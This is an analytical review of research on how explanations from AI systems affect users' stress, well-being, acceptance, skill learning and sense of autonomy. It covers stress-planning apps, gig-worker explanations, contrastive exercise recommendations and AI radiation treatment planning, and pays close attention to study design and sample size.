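The period a questionnaire covers affects how soon an improvement can show up in its scores. Suppose a tool lowers a student's average daily stress by 10 points out of 100, and after a week she fills in a questionnaire about the past month. Even if she averages her days perfectly, her score will fall by only about 2.3 points, because she spent the other 23 days without the tool.

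Life satisfaction changes even more slowly, since it depends on things like health, money and family. If it rose after a 15-minute session with an explanation, the most likely reason would be that the session had put people in a good mood. Momentary ratings can change within minutes, but a sunny day or an attractive screen can also change them. A long study could use daily ratings to detect small changes and the WHO-5 every two weeks to check whether those add up to a change in overall well-being.

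A low stress score is not enough by itself to show well-being, since someone with nothing to do all day may have little stress but also little sense of purpose.

Systems that use sensors to track stress still need to ask people how they feel. *Exploring Data-Driven Approaches to Stress Management* (Koh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 studies of systems that track stress and try to reduce it. One of these systems calculated a stress score from email volume, the number of calendar appointments, the time of day, facial expressions and heart rate. The score had a correlation of only 0.20 with people's own reports of stress, so it accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in those reports.

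Evaluation in this field is often missing or limited. Koh and colleagues found 461 papers on digital systems that used stress tracking to decide how to help people, but excluded 409 of them for having no user study or formal evaluation. Most of the remaining 52 tested usability and short-term effects, and few reported rigorous trials with large, varied groups.

### Planning a less stressful afternoon

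CounterStress suggests less stressful ways to do things that people have to do. Jung and Lee tested it with 12 undergraduates (*Enhancing Stress Coping Planning through Counterfactual Explanations in Personal Informatics*, 2025). Cox and colleagues cite it when they argue for measuring what users gain.

For six weeks, the students reported what they were doing, where they were, who they were with and how stressed they felt on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave an average of 558 reports each, or about 13 a day. The system classed ratings of 3 or more as high stress, and a model learned to estimate the probability of high stress for any combination of activity, place, company and time of day.

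When that probability is 0.5 or more, CounterStress looks for similar situations in which it is lower. For a student who studies alone in the library in the afternoon, it might suggest studying in her dormitory, or in the library with friends in the evening. Each suggestion comes with the new probability, how many things she would have to change and how many times she has been in that situation before. She can also tell the system to keep some things fixed, such as having to study.

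The students tried the system in a laboratory session that included an interview, then used it in daily life for a week while keeping a diary. They preferred suggestions that involved familiar situations and small changes, and paid less attention to how much a suggestion reduced the probability of high stress. This may be sensible, because a suggestion can only reduce stress if the student follows it. But it also means that a suggestion's popularity is a poor guide to how much it would help.

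Some students acted on what they saw. One finished important tasks early in the day, and another ate in restaurants instead of the dormitory or a convenience store. A third wrote a paper in a café with a friend instead of at home alone, and said that this "really helped me keep my stress low".

These results show that people can turn counterfactual explanations into plans, but not how much stress the plans prevented. In their presentation of the study, Jung and Lee report no comparison group and no average change in stress. The only stress measure they describe is the five-point rating, which supplied the data for the model. It is a reasonable way to record momentary stress, but it is not a validated questionnaire like the Perceived Stress Scale.

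The dividing line at 3 would also make the system's own classification a poor measure of improvement. A student whose stress fell from 5 to 3 would still be in the high-stress class, while one whose stress fell from 3 to 2 would count as improved.

A more basic problem is that the situations the model associates with low stress may not cause it. A student might work in cafés only in quiet weeks and in the library before exams. The model will then predict less stress in the café, but moving there the day before an exam may not help her. Jung and Lee recognise this and propose combining counterfactual explanations with causal inference, so that users can check whether a strategy works.

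The same problem arises when models predict changes in scores on better questionnaires. Shibuya, King and colleagues trained models to predict whether scores on the Perceived Stress Scale would rise within a week among people caring for a spouse with dementia. They also generated examples of counterfactual explanations meant to help the carers manage stress. The scale is validated, but the study used it as the prediction target. To find out whether the explanations helped, researchers would have to give them to some carers and compare their later scores with those of carers who didn't receive them.

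Jung and Lee's method could support a stronger test with fairly little extra work, because the students were already used to rating their stress many times a day. The system could show a student its best suggestion on randomly chosen days and an arbitrary situation from her own history on the others. If she felt less stressed on the days with its best suggestion, neither the time of year nor the pleasure of using a new app could easily explain the difference.

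### A well-being score and its explanation

In *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* (2026), Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues used a validated well-being questionnaire to build a prediction and measure its error. They did not use it to test whether explanations made anyone feel better.

The researchers began with a survey of 1,881 Canadian adults, who answered questions about their lives and completed the Mental Health Continuum-Short Form. The researchers converted the form's results to a score from 0 to 100, then trained a simple linear model to predict this score from the answers to 20 questions. Good sleep, freedom to decide when to take breaks at work, seeing friends, a pleasant neighbourhood and volunteering raised the predicted score most. Chronic illness and a lack of support at work were among the things that lowered it.

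The model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in well-being among people it had not seen before. Its predictions were wrong by 15.0 points on average, compared with 17.8 points for guessing the average score every time. This is a modest improvement, and a person who receives a score of 55 learns rather little new about herself.

The experiment on explanations took about 15 minutes and had 1,252 participants, also in Canada. They answered the 20 questions and saw their predicted score in one of six versions. They then rated their satisfaction with the explanation on a five-point scale and completed the well-being questionnaire.

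| Version | What it added to the score | Satisfaction compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | – |
| Comparison | The quarter of the population the score fell in | +0.22 |
| Numbers | Points contributed by each of five lifestyle factors | +0.78 |
| Text | A description of the five factors in plain language | +0.85 |
| Interactive | Controls for changing answers and watching the score move | +0.91 |
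| Chart | The person's own values for the top factors, with a short summary | +0.92 |

The gains are large, but they are partly a result of how the comparison was set up. People in the first group received only a general introduction to the model and then had to rate their satisfaction with an explanation, so they would be expected to be less satisfied than the others.

Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues recommend charts and interactive displays, although satisfaction did not differ significantly among the four versions that described lifestyle factors. The difference between comparing people with the population and giving no explanation narrowly lost significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.055).

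Participants' satisfaction with the explanations had no significant relationship with the size of the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted score and the questionnaire score. Participants presumably had some idea of how their lives were going, so they could have given lower ratings to explanations of scores that did not fit. It seems that a clear explanation can satisfy people just as much when the score it explains is wrong.

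All four explanations also described only factors that raise the predicted score, because the researchers wanted to emphasise strengths in a sensitive area. Someone whose score was low mainly because of a chronic illness would read about her sleep and her friends. This may be kind, but it explains the prediction incompletely, and she might blame her habits for the low score.

The interactive version could also easily lead users to read the results causally, which Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues warn against. When a user raises her answer about volunteering, the dial shows her score going up at once, as if volunteering would make her happier. The data cannot show this, since healthy and contented people may be more likely to volunteer.

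The researchers used the well-being questionnaire to calculate prediction errors and to adjust the satisfaction results. They did not compare average scores across the six groups, although they could have, because participants completed the questionnaire after seeing the explanations. That comparison would have revealed little, because the questionnaire asks about the past month, and an explanation seen in a 15-minute session could only have changed how people remembered that month. A proper test would give people the tool for at least a month and then compare their answers with those of people who had not used it.

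It would also have to use the questionnaire rather than the model's predicted score, even though the prediction needs fewer questions about feelings. The predicted score changes only when the 20 lifestyle answers change. If an explanation persuaded someone to sleep more, their predicted score would rise even if they felt no better.

### Delivery workers and acceptance

Food-delivery platforms use algorithms to assign work, rate performance and impose penalties, and workers often have no human manager to complain to. An explanation of a lower rating could therefore affect a worker's daily life a good deal. Miles Yang, Ying Lu and Fang Lee Cooke tested several kinds of explanation with 1,107 workers from a large platform in China, and summarise the experiment in the Journal of Management Studies' *When AI Becomes Your Boss*.

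The researchers compared counterfactual explanations with factual ones, which give the reasons for a decision. They also compared local explanations, which cover one worker's case, with global ones, which describe how the system works in general. Workers accepted decisions more readily with counterfactual explanations, and responded better to local explanations than to global ones. Combining the two lowered acceptance, which the researchers attribute to cognitive overload (more information than a person can process).

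It matters how much less. The invented figures below show average acceptance on a scale of 1 to 7 under three possible results.

| Explanation | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global and factual | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Global and counterfactual | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Local and factual | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Local and counterfactual | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

If the two benefits added up, the last row would be 5.1. All three results are lower, so a statistical test could find in each case that the two features work less well together. But in result A the combination is still the best explanation, in B it is worse than either feature alone, and in C it is worse than having neither. The researchers' advice against layering explanations makes sense for B and C but would be a mistake for A. Their summary describes a fall in acceptance, which suggests B or C, but it does not give the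 averages.

Their illustration doesn't match the finding very well either. In the example of too much information, a rider called Alex reads that his rating dropped because his "latency" rose by 15 per cent relative to the global average and his acceptance rate deviated from the optimum. This explanation is local, factual and full of jargon, but it contains nothing counterfactual. The recommended alternative, that Alex should accept the next two orders within 30 seconds if he wants a better rating, is both local and counterfactual. The example makes a good case for short, plain explanations, which is a different point from the one about combining two types.

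The researchers' named outcomes are workers' acceptance of the AI's decisions and their view of their relationship with the platform, including whether it is fair, transparent and respectful. Well-being is not among them, and the summary describes no measure of mental effort. Yet Macquarie University's publicity article for the study, *TMI AI* (2026), has a headline about harm to gig workers, suggests that explanations "may be increasing mental strain", and says their design can support or undermine worker well-being. A lower acceptance score is not evidence of strain, because a worker may calmly reject a decision after the explanation convinces her that it was unfair. Explanations could still have these effects, and confusing messages in heavy traffic could certainly be stressful.

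For the same reason, workers' acceptance, like their trust, is desirable only when it is deserved. If a platform penalises a rider for a delay that the restaurant caused, an explanation that makes her accept the penalty helps the platform and may cost her money. An experiment could check for this by including some unjustified penalties and counting how many of them workers challenge.

Workers who accepted the decisions also reported better relations with the platform. Good explanations may improve working relationships, as the researchers believe, or workers who already like the platform may be more willing to accept its decisions. Fair treatment probably contributes to well-being at work, so these ratings are relevant. To establish an effect on well-being, the researchers would also have to ask workers repeatedly about stress, mood or exhaustion over several weeks of deliveries.

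### How many people a study needs

A researcher who wants to measure an effect on well-being needs enough people to distinguish it from chance. Suppose one group receives explanations, another does not, and the researcher compares their average well-being at the end. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations.

The formula follows from how much averages vary by chance. The difference between the averages of two groups of n people each has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(2/n) standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce one that large in only 5 per cent of studies. For a study to have an 80 per cent probability of reaching this threshold, the true effect must be 0.84 standard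 errors beyond it. The effect must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, or d = 2.8√(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula.

The table converts effects into points using the standard deviation of well-being in the Canadian studies, which was about 20 points out of 100. The last column shows how many people must start a study if a third of them drop out, as happened in the gig drivers' week with the earnings forecast.

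| Effect (d) | Points out of 100 | People per group at the end | People per group at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 63 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 392 | 588 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1,568 | 2,352 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people a study needs to detect it. Nobody knows how much explanations affect well-being, but there is little reason to expect a large effect. In Haag's meta-analysis, explanations improved task performance, which they address more directly, by an average of only 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size on well-being would take about 1,940 people in each group.

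Existing studies are much smaller. If Jung and Lee had divided their 12 students into two equal groups, they could have reliably detected only an effect of at least about 1.6 standard deviations, which would be extraordinary for any treatment. The experiment by Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues had just over 200 people in each group, which is ample for detecting differences in satisfaction. On the well-being questionnaire, however, it would reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.28 standard deviations, or 5.5 points, and correcting for comparisons among six groups would raise that minimum.

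A study needs fewer participants if it measures well-being at the start as well as at the end. People who were happy at the start tend to be happy at the end, and a researcher who adjusts for this can multiply the required sample size by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two measurements. If r is 0.7, the requirement falls from 392 people per group to 200. This is one of the easiest improvements to make, since the extra measurement takes each participant a few minutes.

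Giving every participant both versions in turn, as Time2Stop did, can reduce the number of participants needed even further. This design suits momentary ratings better than questionnaires about the past month, whose answers would mix days with explanations and days without them.

### Other reasons for a change in well-being

*Momentary Stressor Logging and Reflective Visualizations* (2024) reports a 100-day study of 122 people who wore smartwatches. When their bodies showed signs of stress, an app asked whether they were stressed and, if so, what the likely cause was. They also received new charts of their own data every week. Over 14 weeks, their stress became less intense and less frequent, according to 26,521 momentary ratings and 1,057 weekly surveys. Participants described fourteen kinds of changes they had made to reduce stress. Despite its size and length, the study could mislead because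 it had nothing to compare these results with.

The charts summarise people's own records and do not explain an AI's prediction, but a study of explanations could follow the same plan. It would last long enough for any of the questionnaires to detect a change, though it would have the same difficulty showing what caused an improvement.

Outside events are one possible cause. Fourteen weeks is about the length of a university term, so stress may fall because exams are over or the weather has improved. Suppose average stress falls from 3.4 to 2.9 on a five-point scale among students who use a planning tool, and from 3.4 to 3.0 among similar students who don't. The tool then accounts for only 0.1 points of the 0.5-point drop.

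People may also join a stress study when they are having a bad time, and then return to normal without any help. Some report more distress in their first survey than in later ones because the questions are new to them. People completed 1,057 weekly surveys, fewer than nine per person over the 14 weeks, so the averages could look better than they should if people tended to skip the survey in their worst weeks.

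Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is especially hard to avoid when measuring well-being, because researchers have only people's own answers to rely on. A student who has spent seven weeks helping to test a stress-reduction app, and likes the people who built it, may be inclined to report that it reduced her stress. Delivery workers could have a different reason to answer positively if they suspect that the platform will see their answers.

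Researchers can help with this problem by giving the comparison group something equally appealing, such as the same app with the reasons left out or with arbitrary suggestions. A comparison group that gets nothing doesn't solve it, because its members know they are missing out. Researchers can also ask the well-being questions separately from the app, as part of a general survey, so that people are less likely to connect the two.

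### Who benefits

An average effect can hide harm to some users. Suppose an explanation raises well-being by 0.4 standard deviations for half of its users and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half. The average effect is a gain of 0.1, and a researcher who reported only that would recommend an explanation that lowers well-being for half of its users.

The benefits could be unequal. In the Canadian experiment, people with lower well-being were less satisfied with the explanations, whichever version they saw. The difference was small, about 0.07 points on the five-point scale for every ten points of well-being, but it suggests that the people who most need such a tool may like it least. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues also note that comparison with other people can frustrate some users. An unhappy person who learns that she is in the lowest quarter of the population could feel worse, particularly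 if the tool does not tell her what she could do about it.

People also differ in how much they can change. A student can often take her work to a café, but someone caring for a spouse with dementia cannot easily choose where to spend the afternoon or with whom. A list of less stressful situations might remind the carer of what she cannot do. CounterStress partly addresses this by letting users hold constant the things they cannot change, though if they hold nearly everything constant, few suggestions will remain.

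Advice can also help one worker while harming others. If a platform ranks its riders against one another, a rider who learns to accept orders faster may move up while another moves down. If every rider follows the same advice, they may all work under more pressure without anyone's ranking improving. An experiment that measured only the riders who received explanations would miss the effect on everyone else.

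Finding out who benefits takes many more people than finding out whether there is a benefit on average. A study comparing people with and without an explanation needs 392 people in each group to detect an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If half of the participants are happier and half are unhappier, it needs 1,568 in each group to detect a difference of that size between the effects on the two halves. Few research teams can run a study that large, but a smaller one can still report how many people's well-being got noticeably worse with and without the explanation.

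## Skill and motivation under contrastive explanations

Skill is easier to test than well-being because researchers can take the AI away and see how well people decide without it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) used such a test in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* to compare ways of explaining an AI's recommendations to 628 people. They also asked about three feelings that psychologists link to motivation, to check whether the people who learned more also felt better about the task.

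### Explaining why one choice beats another

Most explanations of AI recommendations are "unilateral", meaning they give reasons for the AI's choice without mentioning alternatives. A contrastive explanation gives reasons why the AI's choice is better than an alternative, ideally the one the person would have chosen. If a doctor was about to prescribe medicine B and the AI recommends medicine A, she may learn little from a list of A's merits, since B may share most of them. She learns more from reading that B works faster but A is less likely to interact with the patient's other medicines. A contrastive explanation compares two possible answers for the same case, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes the input.

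The idea came partly from *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), a study in which people judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. A recommendation with an explanation helped them choose, but they learned no more from it than from hearing whether their own answer was right. They learned more when the AI gave only the explanation, improving by an average of 0.34 on a scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.14 when they heard only whether they were right. Gajos and Mamykina suspect that people who already have an answer don't think hard about the reasons for it.

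Buçinca and colleagues also blame the content of the explanations, because it seldom addresses what the person has misunderstood. The nutrition explanations were already contrastive in a sense, since with only two meals a fact in favour of one counts against the other. But people still did not learn from them when they also received a recommendation. The new experiment offered more options and named the alternative.

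### Predicting what people would choose

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional people. One was Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor group activities. The AI suggested pilates for her. To explain this suggestion contrastively, the system had to predict what the participant would have suggested instead.

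It began by describing people and exercises in the same terms: intensity, goals and preferences. It then scored each exercise for each person:

score = w · g(x, y)

Here g(x, y) lists how well exercise y suits person x on each feature, and w lists how much each feature matters. The researchers estimated w twice, once from 322 comparisons that an expert in human movement made between exercises, and once from 100 choices that 20 online participants had made without AI.

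These invented numbers show the method with two features.

| Feature | Fit of pilates | Fit of resistance training | Expert's weight | Other people's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building muscle | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Flexibility | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With the expert's weights, pilates scores 3 and resistance training 2, so the AI recommends pilates. With the other weights, resistance training wins 4 to 3, so the system predicts people would choose it. The system then uses the expert's weights to compare the exercises feature by feature. Resistance training is one point ahead on muscle, and pilates is two points ahead on flexibility.

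GPT-4 turned this comparison into sentences. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie and that it may build more muscle, but that pilates would do more for her flexibility. The unilateral version listed everything that made pilates suitable, including its intensity and that people usually do it indoors in a group.

The model's predictions of people's choices were fairly rough. Given two exercises, it picked the one a person preferred 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. For 60 per cent of a set of new characters, it predicted that people would choose the same exercise as the expert. The system then used the exercise the model ranked second, so the exercise it presented as many people's choice was often not the model's top prediction.

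The choice a person would make without the AI may not be the best alternative for an explanation to discuss. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people interpret questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?", which could mean "rather than turn on the air conditioning" or "rather than let Frank do it". The interpretations people chose correlated more strongly with what others thought could have happened instead (0.82) than with what others had expected beforehand (0.58). Similarly, seeing the AI's recommendation may change which alternative a person wants to hear about.

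Replacing the 20 participants with a language model would be cheaper, but the model might not make the same mistakes. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people did little better than chance at recognising AI-written text, while a language model used in their place was right 76.4 per cent of the time.

### Testing skill without the AI

Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned people to five groups. Everyone answered five questions without AI, then 14 with their group's version, then five more without AI. The simulated AI was right on ten of the 14. The table gives scores on the final five questions, adjusted for scores on the first five, and the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

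| Version | Correct without AI afterwards | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Unilateral | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, after the person had made a choice | 43% | 59% |

People who saw contrastive explanations with the predicted choice learned significantly more than people who saw unilateral ones (p = 0.02). The difference was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. Predicted alternatives had only a marginally significant advantage over random ones (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise suited the character in some way. The evidence that contrast helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that predicting what people think helps.

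The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. The researchers recruited 800 people and excluded those who answered suspiciously fast or slowly. In the AI groups only, they also excluded people who scored below 20 per cent or kept choosing the same exercise. Removing weak performers from only the AI groups inflates those groups' results. The comparison between contrastive and unilateral explanations doesn't have this problem, because the same rules applied to both groups.

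The researchers say that the extra learning did not reduce accuracy. While using the AI, people were right 56 per cent of the time with contrastive explanations and 58 per cent with unilateral ones, not a significant difference. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.39 standard deviations worse to 0.10 better with contrastive explanations, so a moderate loss is still possible. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI, which was right 71 per cent of the time.

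Although participants learned something about exercise, contrastive explanations did not reduce their over-reliance on the AI either. One reason may be that whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative was wrong too, and usually less tempting. The AI's errors were also common mistakes, so some people would have made them without any advice. Still, the AI made people less accurate on these questions. People with AI chose the right exercise 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people without it.

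People who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking benefited more from the predicted alternative. They got 52 per cent right afterwards, compared with 42 per cent for people who scored low. With unilateral explanations, the two groups differed by only two percentage points.

People's performance with the AI's help would not have shown any of this learning. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when most of them could ask an AI for hints. Predictions based on the middle period were too high for people who had used the hints and too low for people who had not. People chose whether to ask, so this does not prove that hints held them back, but it does show that assisted performance is a misleading measure of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026)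 argues that current data on AI adoption have the same defect on a large scale, because they record how people use their existing skills but rarely whether they are gaining new ones.

### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

According to self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, people are motivated from within when an activity meets three psychological needs. Buçinca and colleagues measured these needs after the final test with an adapted version of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, a standard questionnaire. Participants rated three or four statements for each need on a five-point scale.

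| Need | Meaning | Example statement |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Feeling effective and skilled | "After working at this task for a while, I felt pretty competent" |
| Autonomy | Feeling that one's actions are one's own choice | "I recommended exercises in the way I wanted to" |
| Relatedness | Feeling connected to others | "I felt I could trust this AI" |

The last row stretches the theory, because relatedness normally concerns other people. Someone could feel close to an AI while having nobody to talk to at work. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) made a similar change when it adapted a relatedness questionnaire to human and AI tutors, keeping the questions about the instructor and dropping the ones about fellow students.

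Contrastive explanations gave people a greater sense of autonomy than unilateral ones, but only when they came before the decision. Whether the alternative was predicted or random made no difference. People who received the explanation after choosing felt less competent, less autonomous and less connected to the AI, although they learned about as much. The researchers had expected this because an AI that criticises every choice can seem like a micromanager. Enjoyment and mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups.

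Studies of students suggest that AI can both satisfy and frustrate these needs. In *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026), students said that chatbots helped most with feelings of incompetence and least with relatedness. Software engineering students interviewed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) had relied heavily on AI and described their work as empty and hollow, which the paper attributes to a loss of autonomy and competence. Both studies rely on students' self-reports and cannot show what the AI caused.

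### Feelings and results

Among the people who had AI help, feeling competent did not correlate with learning. People who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less (−0.09). An employer who judged a tool by whether staff felt more capable could therefore pick one that taught them nothing.

This doesn't quite prove that people misjudged themselves. The questionnaire measured how competent people felt, while the learning measure captured how much they improved, so someone who knew a lot at the start could rightly feel competent without having learned anything. A five-question test is also imprecise, which makes any correlation harder to find. Comparing people's sense of competence with their final score would be more informative.

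*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three alternatives in a study of 85 people. Those who used the ordinary chatbot to study a concept rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, but averaged only 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher graded their explanations, the lowest score of the four groups. Users of a contrastive chatbot, modelled on the work of Buçinca and colleagues, did slightly better than this group on the concept, and their advantage on a logic puzzle was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Users of a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers did significantly better on the puzzle. All three alternatives also offered quizzes and summaries, so the style of explanation may not account for all of the differences.

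The other correlations that Buçinca and colleagues report seem to show a trade-off between overall accuracy and rejecting the AI's wrong suggestions. People who felt more autonomous accepted fewer wrong suggestions (−0.15) but were less accurate overall (−0.15). People who felt more related to the AI were more accurate (0.26) but accepted more wrong suggestions (0.22).

A single habit could produce all four results. Suppose Emma accepts every suggestion and Felix accepts half of them, whether right or wrong. If the AI is right on ten of 14 questions, Emma gets ten right and accepts all four errors. Felix gets five right by accepting good advice and at most two more by finding the right answer himself when he rejects bad advice. Emma is more accurate but also over-relies more. If the AI were right on only four questions, Emma would get four right and Felix could get up to seven. Felix probably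 feels more autonomous than Emma in both cases, so whether autonomy goes with higher or lower accuracy depends on how often the AI is right.

The questionnaire makes these links even closer. One autonomy statement, scored in reverse, was about being "strongly influenced by the AI", which is nearly a question about reliance. One of the three relatedness statements was about trust.

### Restricted choice

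*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a study of drone supervision, found the opposite relationship between autonomy and accuracy. In the study, 274 people watched ten videos of delivery drones in trouble, for example in strong wind or near trees, and had seven seconds to choose a response. The screen always displayed six responses, but in some groups the AI had disabled all but one, two or four. In each of the first nine videos, one of the available responses saved the drone.

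People with only one available response were, unsurprisingly, the most accurate, and they were also the fastest. But they felt less autonomous than everyone else and came to see the work as less meaningful. After the first video, people with one option and people with four rated the work about equally meaningful. After the ninth, people with one option rated it 0.55 points lower on a seven-point scale. The number of options had no detectable effect on motivation, measured by asking whether the task was fun, but ten videos may have been too few for an effect to appear.

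Among people who had at least two options, accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each extra point of perceived autonomy. This doesn't really contradict the exercise experiment, because people there could be right by following the AI, while the drone supervisors had to choose among the remaining options themselves. Success may also have made people feel autonomous. They learned after each video whether they had saved the drone, and one of the two autonomy statements was about being able to prevent crashes independently.

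Two options were enough to restore the feeling of autonomy, and adding more made no significant difference. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could therefore make people feel in control by offering pseudo-choices that change nothing important. The exercise experiment came close to this by accident. When the AI was wrong, the contrastive explanation compared two wrong answers, although people could still pick any of the seven exercises. A high autonomy score is therefore not evidence that people have any real influence over the decision.

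Giving people real control may also leave some of them with less help. In their earlier experiments on choosing the type of help, Buçinca and colleagues found that people who don't much enjoy demanding thought were unlikely to ask for AI advice when it was available only on request.

### Choosing between outcomes

These correlations are a poor basis for design because they compare different people using the same tool, while a designer needs to know what happens when the tool changes. When people were randomly assigned to different types of explanation, contrastive explanations made them feel more autonomous than unilateral ones did, but over-reliance stayed at 58 per cent. Autonomy and over-reliance may still be linked, since a correlation as weak as −0.15 would predict a fall too small for the experiment to detect, but making people feel more autonomous is unlikely to eliminate over-reliance.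 The correlations are more useful as a warning against substituting one measure for another, such as a competence rating for a test.

The group comparisons also show less conflict than the correlations do. Giving the contrastive explanation before the decision led to about as much learning as giving it afterwards, and people felt better about it. Compared with the unilateral version, it improved learning and autonomy but may have slightly reduced accuracy. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on who it affects. A doctor gains the skill, but any extra mistakes affect her patients, so a hospital could reasonably set a minimum accuracy first and then use learning and motivation to choose among the designs that meet it.

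Some conflicts between accuracy and skill are temporary. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) models an algorithm that decides which facts a person will consider. It can select facts she already knows how to use, or more informative ones that she will misjudge until she learns what they mean. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 per cent of cases with the familiar facts. With a new blood test, she is right in 70 per cent of her first 20 cases and 90 per cent after that. She makes two extra mistakes in the first 20 cases and two fewer in the next 20, so after 40 cases she has made as many mistakes as she would have with the familiar facts, and after that she makes fewer. In the model, an algorithm that gives more weight to the future chooses the informative facts more often.

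### Judging explanations by what they teach

In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) propose treating explanations as teaching material. Developers would first use theories of motivation to find out what users want to learn and whether they have the time. They would then set learning objectives, design explanations that make users reflect, and test whether users had met the objectives. The work is a short position paper with no data, and Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty acknowledge that the effect of an explanation may be hard to separate from everything else that influences learning.

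Its most useful requirement is a stated objective. The exercise experiment tested whether people could match familiar exercises to new characters, not whether they could judge an eighth exercise or recognise the cases the AI gets wrong. An explanation could help with one of these tasks but not another. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty suggest that people may sometimes learn enough from a description of a system's limits, without being told how its algorithm works.

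An objective should also say how long the knowledge has to last. Buçinca and colleagues tested people minutes after they had used the AI and acknowledge that the gains may fade. Loss of skill can take much longer to appear. They cite accountants who had used a fixed-asset management system for years and whose loss of skill became apparent only when the system was discontinued. An employer could look for such a loss earlier by asking staff every few months to decide a few old cases without the AI.

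## A year of AI treatment planning in cancer clinics

Some cancer specialists felt their skills slipping within months of starting to use an AI system. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed a tool that drafts radiation treatment plans through its first 12 months of routine use at five hospital sites in North America. They worked with 42 professionals, including 15 radiation oncologists (the doctors who direct the treatment), 12 physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, who work out in detail how to deliver the dose. They held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked.

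A radiation plan must deliver enough radiation to kill the tumour while sparing the healthy organs nearby. Planners judge a plan partly by its dose-volume histogram, a set of curves showing how much of each organ receives at least a given dose. The tool, a commercial product that the researchers call RadPlan, predicts what doses are achievable and drafts a plan for clinicians to check and adjust. Mistakes are serious because nobody can undo a dose. But several plans may be valid for the same patient, so the researchers could not simply count right and wrong decisions.

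### Faster planning and "intuition rust"

RadPlan was a success by the usual measures, although Ehsan and colleagues do not explain how the gains were measured. Clinicians' accounts were less positive.

| Aspect | Conventional result | Clinicians' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Planning about 15% faster | Approving plans too quickly, and planning more slowly without the tool |
| Plan quality | Slightly better dose plans | Exploring fewer alternatives |
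| Confidence | Higher self-reported confidence | Self-doubt, even when they disagreed with the AI |
| Professional identity | No measure | Fear of becoming "button-pushers" |

The two results on confidence are compatible if people felt surer of the plans they made with RadPlan and less sure of themselves.

One senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complicated plan, but after months of using RadPlan, he did so less often. The researchers call this "intuition rust" and describe such early changes as asymptomatic because they do not show up in measures of speed or quality.

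They also saw people work differently. One dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped after one or two. No errors resulted, and if RadPlan's first draft is good, making fewer alternatives may just be efficient. Experienced clinicians were more careful with unusual cases, and one oncologist ignored the AI's plan for a palliative patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted the tool even when a case was complex.

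By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. A few colleagues had taken precautions. One made a plan without the AI every week, and another ran a weekly bet in which the team guessed RadPlan's output before running it and whoever came closest won a free coffee.

The study also bears on well-being, which includes a sense of purpose. Early in the year, clinicians called RadPlan a "teammate" or an "assistant". Later, some feared becoming "AI babysitters" who kept their jobs but lost what made the work meaningful. Some also worried that managers would see them as interchangeable, though no manager acted that way during the study. The researchers did not use a well-being questionnaire, so they cannot say how common or severe these feelings were.

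### Explanations from colleagues

When clinicians raised concerns, the researchers added a layer to RadPlan that showed who had done what to a plan, when and why. An entry might record that a physicist had lowered the dose near the spinal cord because the patient had already received radiation there. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) presents this approach, called social transparency, as a way to explain the combined work of people and AI without changing the model or seeing inside it.

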